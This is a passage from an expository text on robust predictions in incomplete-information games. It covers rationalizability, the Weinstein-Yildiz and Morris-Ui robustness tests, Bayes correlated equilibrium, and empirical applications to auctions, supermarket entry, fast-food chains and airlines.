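3. Let type B₂ of player 1 give probability 1/2 to "θ, and player 2 is B₁" and 1/2 to "θ′, and player 2 is N₁". Bet is again the only ICR action. Both B₁ and N₁ think θ and θ′ equally likely, so B₂ has the original type's beliefs at the first two orders.

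Repeating the last step gives a type Bₖ that has the same first k orders of beliefs as the original type and has to bet. A similar construction gives a type Nₖ that also shares those beliefs but must not bet. Each round starts with the conjecture that supports an action and replaces the belief that the opponent makes a certain choice with the belief that the opponent is a type that can't reasonably choose anything else.

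If an action only ties for best, the proof first breaks the tie by moving a little probability to the state in which that action is dominant, so the theorem guarantees only almost the same beliefs.

The beliefs of B₁ and B₂ fit no common prior, but the result doesn't depend on that. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the perturbed types can also come from finite structures with a common prior. This applies to the betting game too. The earlier argument that a common prior rules out betting assumed that betting never creates a joint gain, and in the bonus state it does.

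### What the theorem means for refinements

If a type has only one ICR action, every refinement that selects an action for that type must select that one. An analyst who uses Pareto dominance to predict an attack therefore has to predict Hold for some types whose beliefs look the same at every order the analyst has checked.

Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction robust if it remains true under the same refinement in every finite common-prior structure with nearly the same beliefs up to some finite order. They prove that a refinement's robust predictions are exactly those that hold for all ICR actions, so the analyst could have made them without the refinement. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, they extend the idea to repeated games. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can secure alone, there are perturbed types for which those are the only rationalizable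 payoffs.

Types with a single ICR action are also typical in a topological sense. Every type has such types arbitrarily close to it, and each of them keeps its one action under small enough changes in beliefs. Types with several ICR actions aren't necessarily improbable, because a set of types can be typical in this sense and still have low probability.

### Why the full ICR set does not have this defect

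ICR is upper hemicontinuous. If a sequence of types converges to tᵢ and an action is ICR for every type in the sequence, the action is also ICR for tᵢ. In a finite game, a small enough change in beliefs can therefore remove actions from the ICR set but can't add any.

The proof takes the conjectures that support the action along the sequence. Some subsequence of them converges, because the probabilities can't escape to infinity, and the limit matches the beliefs of tᵢ. The action is a best reply to each conjecture, and it remains one in the limit. The same argument works round by round, so the limiting conjecture puts weight only on surviving actions. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proved the result for finite games, and Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Infinite Games*, extend it to many games with infinitely many actions and states.

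In the launch game with nobody informed, the ICR set is {Pilot} for the firm and {Stock} for the supplier. Suppose the supplier assigns probability 0.1 to the firm being one that would be paid to drop the product. The supplier then expects a launch or a pilot with probability at least 0.9. Stock therefore earns at least 1.8 and Refuse at most 1.2, so the supplier still stocks.

Under the richness condition, no strict refinement of ICR is upper hemicontinuous in this way. Bayes-Nash equilibrium lacks this property even when beliefs of every order stay the same, as in the betting game with signals b and n.

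### Are the perturbed types plausible?

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the richness condition gives up all common knowledge of payoffs, which makes the test needlessly demanding in many settings. Suppose the players commonly know that θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then both players attacking is an equilibrium under every information structure, because an attack earns θ when the other player attacks too. A refinement that always selects this equilibrium therefore makes the same prediction whatever else the players believe.

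Automatic messages and imaginary bonuses may also seem too contrived to worry about. But ordinary noise can have the same effect. Weinstein and Yildiz recall a 1993 result by Carlsson and van Damme, in which each player sees θ with a small independent error. Under mild conditions, a player then attacks if their signal is above 1/2 and holds if it is below, which is the risk-dominant choice. This seemed to be a good argument for risk dominance until Morris and Shin added a public signal y. In their version, as the errors shrink, the threshold approaches the solution x of

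x = Φ(√π · (x − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If y = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If y = 0.6, it is about 0.29, so a player with a private signal of 0.4 attacks, even though the private signals are far more accurate than the public one.

A stronger reply is that the awkward types may be very unlikely. Suppose an analyst gives probability 0.8 to common knowledge that θ = 0.4 and 0.1 to each version of the electronic mail game, and then learns that player 1's knowledge of θ = 0.4 extends through 11 orders. In either version, player 1 reaches a count of 11 or more with probability 1/2 × (1/4)⁵ = 1/2048. Common knowledge is now more than 8,000 times as likely as the two alternatives together, so the analyst can reasonably apply a refinement to the common-knowledge game. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this reasoning when there really is a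 stage, with known probabilities, before the players learn their types. They developed their test for situations without such a stage, where the prior is only a device for describing beliefs.

### Games that are close in probability

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, start from a game with known payoffs and consider every nearby game with a common prior. A game is nearby if, under that prior, the players have the original payoffs with high probability and each knows their own. A Nash equilibrium of the original game is robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour.

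This test excludes both versions of the electronic mail game above, because θ = 0.4 has a prior probability of only 1/2 in each. Suppose instead that the other value of θ has a small probability ε and each message gets lost with probability ε, as in a chain that Gossner and Veiel use for another game. Each player then gives probability 1/(2 − ε), just over one half, to the other having the lower count.

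If the other value is −0.4, Hold still spreads along the whole chain, because a player attacks only if the other is at least 60% likely to attack. At ε = 0.01, everyone holds although θ = 0.4 with probability 0.99, so attacking together is not robust. If the other value is 1.2, player 2 with count 0 attacks, but player 1 with count 1 expects this with probability only 0.503. That is too low to force an attack, so all later types hold in some equilibrium. As Weinstein and Yildiz point out, a nearby model in Kajii and Morris's sense can select Hold but not Attack.

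Some refinements thus survive this narrower set of perturbations. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, or if it satisfies a generalization of risk dominance to many players and actions. But they show that many games have no robust equilibrium, even if they have a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching alone. Without a common prior, according to Weinstein and Yildiz, a robust equilibrium can exist only if all players except one have dominant strategies.

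### When the original game already has uncertainty

*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, revised September 2026) extends the test to games where players are uncertain about payoffs from the start. The analyst's model has a common prior and one type for each belief hierarchy. A game is nearby if it meets three conditions for a small number ε.

- It contains the model's states, with the same payoffs, and perhaps others.
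- With probability at least 1 − ε, every player is certain that their own payoff function is one from the model.
- Its types correspond to the model's types so that the prior probabilities differ by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − ε, each player's beliefs about the state and the others' types also differ by at most ε.

The nearby game may contain duplicated types, which the analyst can't detect from belief hierarchies, so Morris and Ui look for robust belief-invariant BCE. In a belief-invariant BCE, a player learns nothing about the state or the others' types from the mediator's recommendation. It is robust if every sufficiently close game has a belief-invariant BCE with nearly the same joint probabilities of actions, types and states.

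#### A game with no robust Bayes-Nash equilibrium

In Liu's game, two players choose α or β without knowing the state. They want to make the same choice in state θ₁ and different choices in state θ₂. Morris and Ui add a rare state in which player 1 must choose α and player 2 wants to differ. The state depends on a random number n, which takes each value 0, 1, 2, … with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε. The rare state occurs when n is 0, θ₁ when n is odd, and θ₂ when n is even and positive. Player 1 learns only which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and player 2 learns only which of the groups {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains it.

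Player 1 chooses α at {0}. Player 2 at {0, 1} thinks n = 0 slightly more likely than n = 1, so chooses β to differ from player 1. Player 1 at {1, 2} thinks n = 1 slightly more likely than n = 2, so also chooses β to match player 2. Player 2 at {2, 3} then chooses α to differ from player 1 at n = 2, and player 1 at {3, 4} chooses α to match player 2 at n = 3. The pattern repeats every four numbers.

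This is the only equilibrium. As ε shrinks, its outcome approaches one in which the players always match in θ₁ and always differ in θ₂, with the two ways of doing so equally likely in each state. The mediator in Liu's game produced this outcome, which gives each player a payoff of 1. No Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the analyst's model comes close to it, so none is robust.

#### A sufficient condition

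Some games have a potential function, a function v(a, θ) that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Morris and Ui prove that the belief-invariant decision rules with the highest expected potential form a robust set. If only one rule attains that maximum, it is robust. In Liu's game the players' common payoff is a potential, and only the mediator's rule reaches the maximum expected value of 1.

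Their general theorem uses a generalized potential, which applies when the mediator recommends a set of actions to each player, who then chooses from it. The function assigns a number to each combination of recommended sets and state. Whatever a player believes about the others' sets, actions and the state, any set that maximizes the function's expected value must contain at least one of the player's best replies. The belief-invariant BCE that maximize a generalized potential form a robust set. Every game has a trivial generalized potential, in which the mediator recommends all actions to everyone, but it shows only that the set of all belief-invariant BCE is robust. Smaller recommended sets can give a sharper prediction.

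A unique belief-invariant BCE is therefore robust. So Pilot and Stock is robust in the launch game when nobody is informed, and not betting is robust in the betting game at p = 1/2.

#### When the robust outcome is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium

In a supermodular game, players gain more from raising their own action when the others raise theirs. For such games with a potential, Morris and Ui take any belief-invariant BCE that maximizes the potential and have each type always choose the highest action it ever chooses in that BCE. This gives a Bayes-Nash equilibrium that also maximizes the potential, and so does using the lowest actions instead. If the maximizer is unique, each type's highest and lowest actions must be the same, so the robust outcome is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

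The attack game is supermodular, and its potential is θ when both players attack, 1 − θ when both hold, and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0.4, the potential is 0.6 when both hold and 0.4 when both attack, so Hold is robust. Morris and Ui also analyse a version where θ varies and each player can narrow it down to two neighbouring values. In the robust equilibrium, players choose the risk-dominant action, as in Carlsson and van Damme's result, even though neither action is dominant at any θ in the analyst's model.

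The potential condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In 2020, Oyama and Takahashi proved a converse for almost all supermodular games with two actions and known payoffs. Whether an analogous result holds when payoffs are uncertain is an open question.

### Nearby beliefs and unknown signals

The union formula applies when the analyst knows the payoffs but the players may believe anything about the states in the basic game. The tests above apply when the analyst knows the players' beliefs almost exactly but the players may have small or remote doubts about the payoffs themselves, so a prediction can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

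If nobody is informed in the launch game, the prediction "the firm pilots" still holds after any sufficiently small change in beliefs. But it fails if the firm receives a market study that is right 80% of the time, because a favourable report changes the firm's beliefs by more than that.

In the betting game, Not is the best reply to Not in both states, so nobody betting is an equilibrium under every information structure. A refinement can keep selecting it whatever signals the players receive about θ and θ′. Signals such as b and n add an equilibrium with betting, which the refinement can rule out. But it can't rule out betting for type Bₖ, because betting is that type's only ICR action. So at p = 1/2, not betting passes Morris and Ui's test but fails Weinstein and Yildiz's, because Bₖ can be close to the original type in its first k orders of belief while belonging to a game that is far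 from the original in probability.

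## How much can be ruled out in economic models?

In some economic models, the payoffs alone determine what every player does, while in others the analyst can't rule out any action without knowing something about the players' information. Which case applies often depends on one number, such as how strongly players react to each other or how much an investment costs.

### Linear best replies

In a game that Bergemann and Morris use as an illustration, each of I players has a payoff type θᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses an action aᵢ in the same range. Players know their own payoff types and think every combination of the others' types possible. Player i's best reply is

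aᵢ = θᵢ + γ · E[Σ (aⱼ − θⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the other players and E is the expectation under player i's conjecture. (If this number lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the player chooses the nearer end.) A player who expects everyone else to match their own types does the same, so matching is an ex post equilibrium. The number γ measures how strongly a player reacts to expected departures from it. With a positive γ, a player who expects the others to overshoot also overshoots. With a negative γ, the player undershoots to compensate.

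Deletion shows whether anything other than matching is possible.

1. At the start, an opponent's action can be at most 1 away from their type, so the sum lies between −(I − 1) and I − 1. Player i's best reply is therefore within |γ|(I − 1) of θᵢ.
2. In the next round, no opponent can be further than |γ|(I − 1) from their type, so the best reply is within (|γ|(I − 1))² of θᵢ.
3. After k rounds, player i's remaining actions run from θᵢ − (|γ|(I − 1))ᵏ to θᵢ + (|γ|(I − 1))ᵏ, cut off at 0 and 1.

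If |γ| is below 1/(I − 1), the interval shrinks to θᵢ alone, and the analyst knows exactly what each payoff type does. With three players and γ = 0.3, each round multiplies the bound on the distance from θᵢ by 0.6. A player of type 0.5 can still take any action after one round, but only actions from 0.14 to 0.86 after two and actions within 0.01 of 0.5 after ten. If |γ| is 1/(I − 1) or more, deletion removes nothing. This threshold falls as the number of players rises, and with eleven players it is 0.1.

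The intervals don't always shrink to a single point. In Battigalli's duopoly they shrink to a range of outputs, because each firm reacts to its rival's output and firm 1 doesn't know firm 2's cost. Here, by contrast, players react only to the differences between the others' actions and their types, and these differences shrink to zero.

A common prior makes a difference only when γ is negative and there are at least three players. The game then has a unique Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE), the concept that collects everything players with a common prior might do after extra signals, whenever γ is between −1 and 1/(I − 1). Bergemann and Morris take this from their earlier work on games with a potential function, but there is a short direct argument if payoffs fall with the squared distance from the best reply. Write dᵢ = aᵢ − θᵢ. An obedient player's action is as close to the best reply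 as the range permits, so θᵢ and the best reply can't lie on the same side of it. This means that dᵢ² ≤ γ · dᵢ · E[Σ dⱼ]. Averaging under the common prior and adding over all players gives

(1 + γ) · E[Σ dᵢ²] ≤ γ · E[(Σ dᵢ)²].

If γ is between −1 and 0, the left side can't be negative and the right side can't be positive, so every dᵢ is zero. If γ is positive, we use (Σ dᵢ)² ≤ I · Σ dᵢ². The inequality then forces every dᵢ to be zero when 1 + γ > γI, that is, when γ < 1/(I − 1).

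With three players and γ = −0.8, only matching is possible with a common prior, but every action is possible without one. All three players can then overshoot at once, each expecting the other two to undershoot. This can't happen with a common prior because the players average over the same probabilities.

Bergemann and Morris (2013) study a similar game with a continuum of players and a common prior, in which the best reply is aᵢ = r · Eᵢ[A] + s · Eᵢ[θ] + k, where A is the average action in the population. Averaging both sides shows that the mean action is (s · E[θ] + k)/(1 − r) under every information structure. If r = 0.5, s = 1, k = 0 and θ is 10 on average, the mean action is 20. How much actions vary depends on the players' information. If nobody learns anything about θ, everyone chooses 20 whatever θ is, and if everyone sees θ, everyone chooses 2θ. The analyst can bound this variation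 but can't determine it exactly.

### Investing together

Two players each choose whether to invest. Investing costs c, and player i gets a return xᵢ(θ) only if both invest. Both returns are above c in a good state and below c in a bad state. Staying out always survives deletion, because it is the best reply when the other player stays out.

Bergemann and Morris call an event a common possibility for a player if the player gives positive probability to the event, to the event being true and the other player giving it positive probability, and so on. They show (Proposition 1) that investing is belief-free rationalizable for a player exactly when a good state is a common possibility for that player. In each round of deletion, investing survives for a type that thinks it possible that both the state is good and the other player is a type for whom investing has survived, because the right signal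 could make the first type almost certain of both.

Interim correlated rationalizability (ICR) uses each type's actual probabilities, so the size of the cost c matters. Suppose the return is x in every good state and zero in every bad one. Investing is then worthwhile if the player gives probability at least c/x to "the state is good and the other player invests". An event is repeated common p-belief for a player if the player gives probability at least p to the event, to "the event is true and the other player gives it probability at least p", and so on. Investing is ICR for a player exactly when the event "the state is good" is repeated common (c/x)-belief for that player (Proposition 3).

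The information structure with four types from the discussion of common priors shows how different the two conditions are.

| State | Player 1's type | Player 2's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | A | B | 0.40 |
| Good | C | B | 0.35 |
| Good | C | D | 0.25 |

Type A is certain of a bad state and stays out. For B, C and D, a good state is a common possibility, so investing is belief-free rationalizable whenever c is below x. Under ICR, type B is critical because it gives probability 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, to a good state and an opponent of type C. Suppose x is 10. If c is 4, the threshold c/x is 0.4, and investing is ICR for all three types. If c is 5, the threshold is 0.5, so investing is ruled out for B, then for C, then for D, as in the earlier game with these types.

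Adding a common prior to ICR rules out nothing more here. Players gain more from investing when the other invests, so if everyone invests wherever ICR permits it, the result is an equilibrium. Signals about the state matter much more. Suppose that neither player knows anything about the state, a good state has probability 0.4, x is 10 and c is 5. ICR rules out investing, because 0.4 is below c/x = 0.5. But in a BCE, a player can invest up to 80% of the time. Obedience requires 10 times the probability that the state is good and both invest to be at least 5 times the probability that the player invests. The first probability is at most 0.4, so the second is at most 0.8. The players reach this limit if signals lead both to invest whenever the state is good and two thirds of the time when it is bad.

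### Trading

In a trading game, such as the betting game, the two players' returns have opposite signs in every state. The trade happens only if both accept, and accepting costs a small fee c whether or not the trade happens. Accepting is belief-free rationalizable for player 1 exactly when player 1 thinks it possible to gain, thinks it possible to gain while player 2 also thinks it possible to gain, and so on (Proposition 2). Bergemann and Morris credit Morris and Skiadas (2000) with essentially the same result.

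Suppose player 2 knows the state and player 1 doesn't. Player 2 refuses in any state that favours player 1. Player 1 can then gain only in states where player 2 refuses, so player 1 refuses too. Player 2 then refuses in the remaining states as well. This rules out trade even if the players have no common prior, whatever further signals they receive. If neither player knows the state, both may accept.

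Proposition 5 gives the same condition for ICR but, as the betting game showed, it can fail if the fee is too large. In the proof, player i expects the other to accept only at one combination of a state θ* and a type t*, where player i gains and the other might accept. Accepting then earns player i

πᵢ(t*, θ*) · xᵢ(θ*) − c,

which is negative if the probability times the gain is less than c. Bergemann and Morris don't state how small c must be. In a finite information structure, the proof works if c is no greater than the smallest positive product of this kind, which is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the betting game at p = 0.1.

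### First-price auctions

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bids depend on what bidders know about the item and each other, so a seller may want to know the lowest revenue that any information could lead to. *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2017) answers this for bidders with a common prior by finding the lowest distribution of winning bids across all information structures and equilibria.

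Suppose an item is worth the same to two bidders, and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If neither bidder knows more than this, both bid 50. The seller can't earn more than 50 on average, because the bidders would then lose money. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* gives a lower bound on the seller's average revenue, which works out to 16.67 here, a third of the average value.

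The following information structure reaches this bound. Each bidder sees a signal between 0 and 100, the signals are independent, and each falls below s with probability √(s/100). The item is worth the higher of the two signals, so its value is below s with probability s/100, as required. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of their signal. A bidder with signal 25, for example, bids 8.33. The other bidder has a lower signal half the time, and this bidder then wins an item worth 25 and pays 8.33, for an average profit of 8.33 across all cases. By bidding 33.33, the highest bid anyone makes, the bidder would always win. The item would then be worth 41.67 on average, and the average profit would again be 8.33.

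Every bid in between also earns 8.33, and any lower bid earns less. Bergemann and colleagues find that this indifference between a bidder's own bid and all higher bids characterizes the worst case for the seller.

Adding bidders raises the lower bound on revenue, but never to half the average value. With n bidders and the same values, the bound is (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of the average value, which is 40% for three bidders and 47% for ten. The earlier discussion paper *First Price Auctions with General Information Structures* reports that revenue is highest when the bidders know who values the item most but that bidder has only partial information about the others' values.

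### Estimating payoffs from behaviour

An economist with data on what people did can look for the payoffs that could have produced the data. For each candidate set of payoffs, a linear program checks whether some Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) has the observed frequencies of actions. The candidates that pass form what econometricians call the identified set. Any mixture of BCE is also a BCE, so the method still works when people in different auctions or markets have different information and play different equilibria.

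Bergemann and Morris show that, in the continuum game, even an economist with data on both actions and states can't determine the sign of r without restrictions on information. The economist therefore can't tell whether players want to raise or lower their actions when the others raise theirs.

#### Bids

In *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani applied this method to auctions. They first simulated auctions of items worth the same to all bidders, using four known distributions of values. In the table, the economist knows the type of distribution but has to estimate its parameter. The last two columns give 95% confidence sets.

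| Distribution of values | True parameter | Unlimited data | 100 auctions | 500 auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.2 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Poisson | 4 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 6.5 | 3.0 to 5.5 |
| Geometric | 0.2 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.15 to 0.28 |

The sets are narrow with unlimited data, so most of the uncertainty in these simulations comes from the size of the sample, not from the economist's not knowing what information the bidders have. If the economist doesn't know the type of distribution, the method still recovers the average value accurately, but the bounds on the standard deviation are loose.

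They then studied auctions of drilling rights off the coasts of Louisiana and Texas. Of 3,036 auctions, 584 had exactly two bidders, whose bids averaged $991 per acre. The model assumes that the value per acre is the same for both bidders and follows a normal distribution cut off at zero and $40,000. In the confidence region, the mean of the underlying normal distribution runs from 0 to about $4,000 and its standard deviation from near 0 to $6,000. The region excludes most of the possible values but still includes means about four times the average bid.

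The lower bound on revenue is less useful here. It is derived from only one kind of deviation, in which a bidder raises their bid by a random amount. An economist who has seen the bids can check every deviation, and Syrgkanis and colleagues give an example where using the revenue bound alone would make the interval for the average value twice as wide.

In another kind of auction, the bidders' information hardly matters. Suppose that bidders know what the item is worth to them, that bids are continuous, and that each bid reveals the bidder's value. Let G(x | b) be the probability that all rival bids are below x when this bidder bids b, and let g be its density. Bidding b′ instead of b earns (v − b′) · G(b′ | b). This must be highest at b′ = b, so its derivative is zero there, which gives

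v = b + G(b | b)/g(b | b).

The economist can estimate the right-hand side from the bids and calculate every value exactly, without knowing anything else about the information. Syrgkanis and colleagues drop the condition that bids reveal values when the values are independent. Without it, bidders with different values might make the same bid because they know different things about their rivals, and then the formula gives only an average of those values.

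#### Opening a store

Economists also use games to study which firms enter which markets. They usually assume either that each firm knows its rivals' profits exactly or that it knows only its own. Grieco (2014), in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, made an early attempt to relax these assumptions with a model that allows a range of information structures. He applied it to grocery stores and found that stricter assumptions could produce qualitatively misleading predictions about changes in the market.

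*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) goes further and uses BCE to cover every information structure in which firms know at least their own profits. It studies whether large shopping malls drive out local supermarkets in Italy. Competition from a rival supermarket group seems to reduce profits more than competition from a mall does. Estimating the model with complete information rules out strong effects of competition on profits, but the robust model doesn't rule them out.

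The two models also lead to different policy conclusions. Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider removing the malls from markets that have no other supermarket. With complete information, this substantially raises, on average, the maximum probability that at least two supermarket groups enter. Under the weaker assumptions, removing the mall may or may not bring in two competitors.

In *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, Koh (2023) studies where McDonald's and Burger King had restaurants in 2010, using 54,940 urban census tracts in the United States. Neither chain was present in 74% of the tracts, only McDonald's in 15%, only Burger King in 6% and both in 5%. The chains can see each other's restaurants and rarely reverse their decisions. A McDonald's open in one year was still open three years later in 95% of cases. Koh therefore proposes Bayes stable equilibrium, which differs from BCE in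 that the mediator publicly announces all the firms' actions. Each firm must want to keep its action after seeing the other's and drawing conclusions from it.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how a Burger King in the same tract affects a McDonald's profit. Effects are measured in standard deviations of the part of profit that the economist can't observe.

| What the chains know at least | BCE | Bayes stable equilibrium |
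|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the unobserved part of profit | −4.83 to 1.92 | −1.83 to 1.62 |
| McDonald's knows its own | −4.85 to −0.17 | −0.89 to −0.14 |
| Each chain knows its own | −4.85 to −2.11 | No value fits |

Without an assumption about what the chains know, the economist can't tell whether a Burger King harms a McDonald's. If the economist assumes that each chain knows its own profit, Bayes stable equilibrium can't explain the data. Under that assumption it is equivalent to Nash equilibrium without randomizing under complete information, so the data also reject that common model, unless Koh's assumptions about profits are wrong. The middle row fits reports that McDonald's does the best market research in the industry and that competitors follow it to good locations.

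### Testing what firms know

An economist can test how much firms know instead of guessing. Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, use the fact that more information never enlarges the set of BCE. If firms know at least what some baseline specifies, the observed frequencies must come from a BCE of that baseline, apart from sampling error. If no payoffs make this possible, the economist rejects the hypothesis that firms know at least that much.

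They ask whether an airline with a hub at an airport knows more about its competitors' profits than they know about its own. The data cover 1,810 US routes with a hub at one end or both in the first quarter of 2019, which they sort into 16 types by size and by the airlines' presence at the airports. In the baseline, the hub airline knows every airline's profits and the others know only their own. The test rejects this in seven of the 16 types, including six of the eight types of large market. (The paper's introduction reports two rejections under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests, but its table of results shows seven under both.)

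A rejection can mean that the hub airline knows less than the baseline specifies, or that information is distributed differently among the airlines. Han and colleagues favour the first explanation because the rejections occur mostly in large, competitive markets.

Failing to reject a baseline is weak evidence for it. Han and colleagues simulated an entry game in which each firm received a signal, possibly wrong, about part of its rival's profit. They then tested the baseline assumption that each firm knows that part. When the signal was only slightly unreliable, the outcome frequencies still matched some BCE of the baseline, so no test based on BCE could have detected that the assumption was false.

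### When the bounds are too wide

The usual complaint about these methods is that the bounds can be too wide to use. Koh concludes from the burger data that some assumption about information is necessary, and Han and colleagues note that predictions about a new policy may be uninformative. Koh simulates the effect of better access to healthy food in 185 Mississippi tracts. Even assuming that McDonald's knows its own profits, the BCE bounds on the probability of a Burger King in a tract run from 0 to 1. The expected number of chains in a tract is between 0.10 and 1.18 before the change and between 0.03 and 1.17 after it.

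Koh addresses this by using Bayes stable equilibrium, in which firms can see each other's choices and are free to revise them. The bounds on the number of chains then move from 0.28–1.01 to 0.15–0.79. The probability of a McDonald's, which is 0.30 in the data, is at most 0.23 after the change, so the economist can predict a fall of at least seven percentage points. This precision comes from a stronger assumption about behaviour, which wouldn't suit sealed bids or decisions that are expensive to reverse.

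Another remedy is to assume that players have at least some minimum information, as in the middle row of Koh's table, and to test that assumption where possible. Bergemann and Morris show how this assumption narrows the predictions in the continuum game. For a given correlation between players' actions, assuming a more precise public signal rules out both very low and very high correlation between a player's action and the state, while assuming a more precise private signal rules out only very low correlation.

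The simplest way to predict the effects of a new policy allows firms to have any information after the change, even information that couldn't have produced the original data. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed in 2019 how to keep the unknown information structure the same before and after. Magnolfi and Roncoroni use this method in some of their predictions and find that it can narrow the intervals. The method is reasonable only if the policy doesn't change what the firms know.

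Another way to try to narrow the set is to assume that information is costly. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, Denti and Ravid (2023) let players choose what to learn, at a cost that rises with how informative it is. If two recommendations lead to different beliefs, no single action can be optimal after both, because the player could take that action after both and avoid the cost of telling them apart.

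In one example, Ann and Bob each fund project A, fund project B or keep their money in the market. They earn 2 each if both fund the better project, 1 each if both fund the worse one, and nothing otherwise. Any pattern in which they always make the same choice is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, including one in which they sometimes stay in the market and sometimes fund a project together. That pattern is ruled out if information is costly. A player who expects the other to stay in the market earns nothing whatever they do, so funding the project is optimal whether the other stays in the market or funds it too, and learning which will happen isn't worth paying for.

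But the restriction disappears after a tiny change in payoffs. If the market returns slightly less than zero, both investors always fund some project, and costly information no longer excludes any of the remaining BCE, except perhaps some that are arbitrarily close to ones it permits. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, every BCE is arbitrarily close to others that are consistent with costly information, so assuming that information is costly doesn't narrow the predictions.

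Having to pay for information does change the predictions about welfare, because the players may have to spend what they gain from information on acquiring it. In the modified example, each investor's lowest possible payoff is 0.6 if information is free and 0.5 if they have to pay for it.
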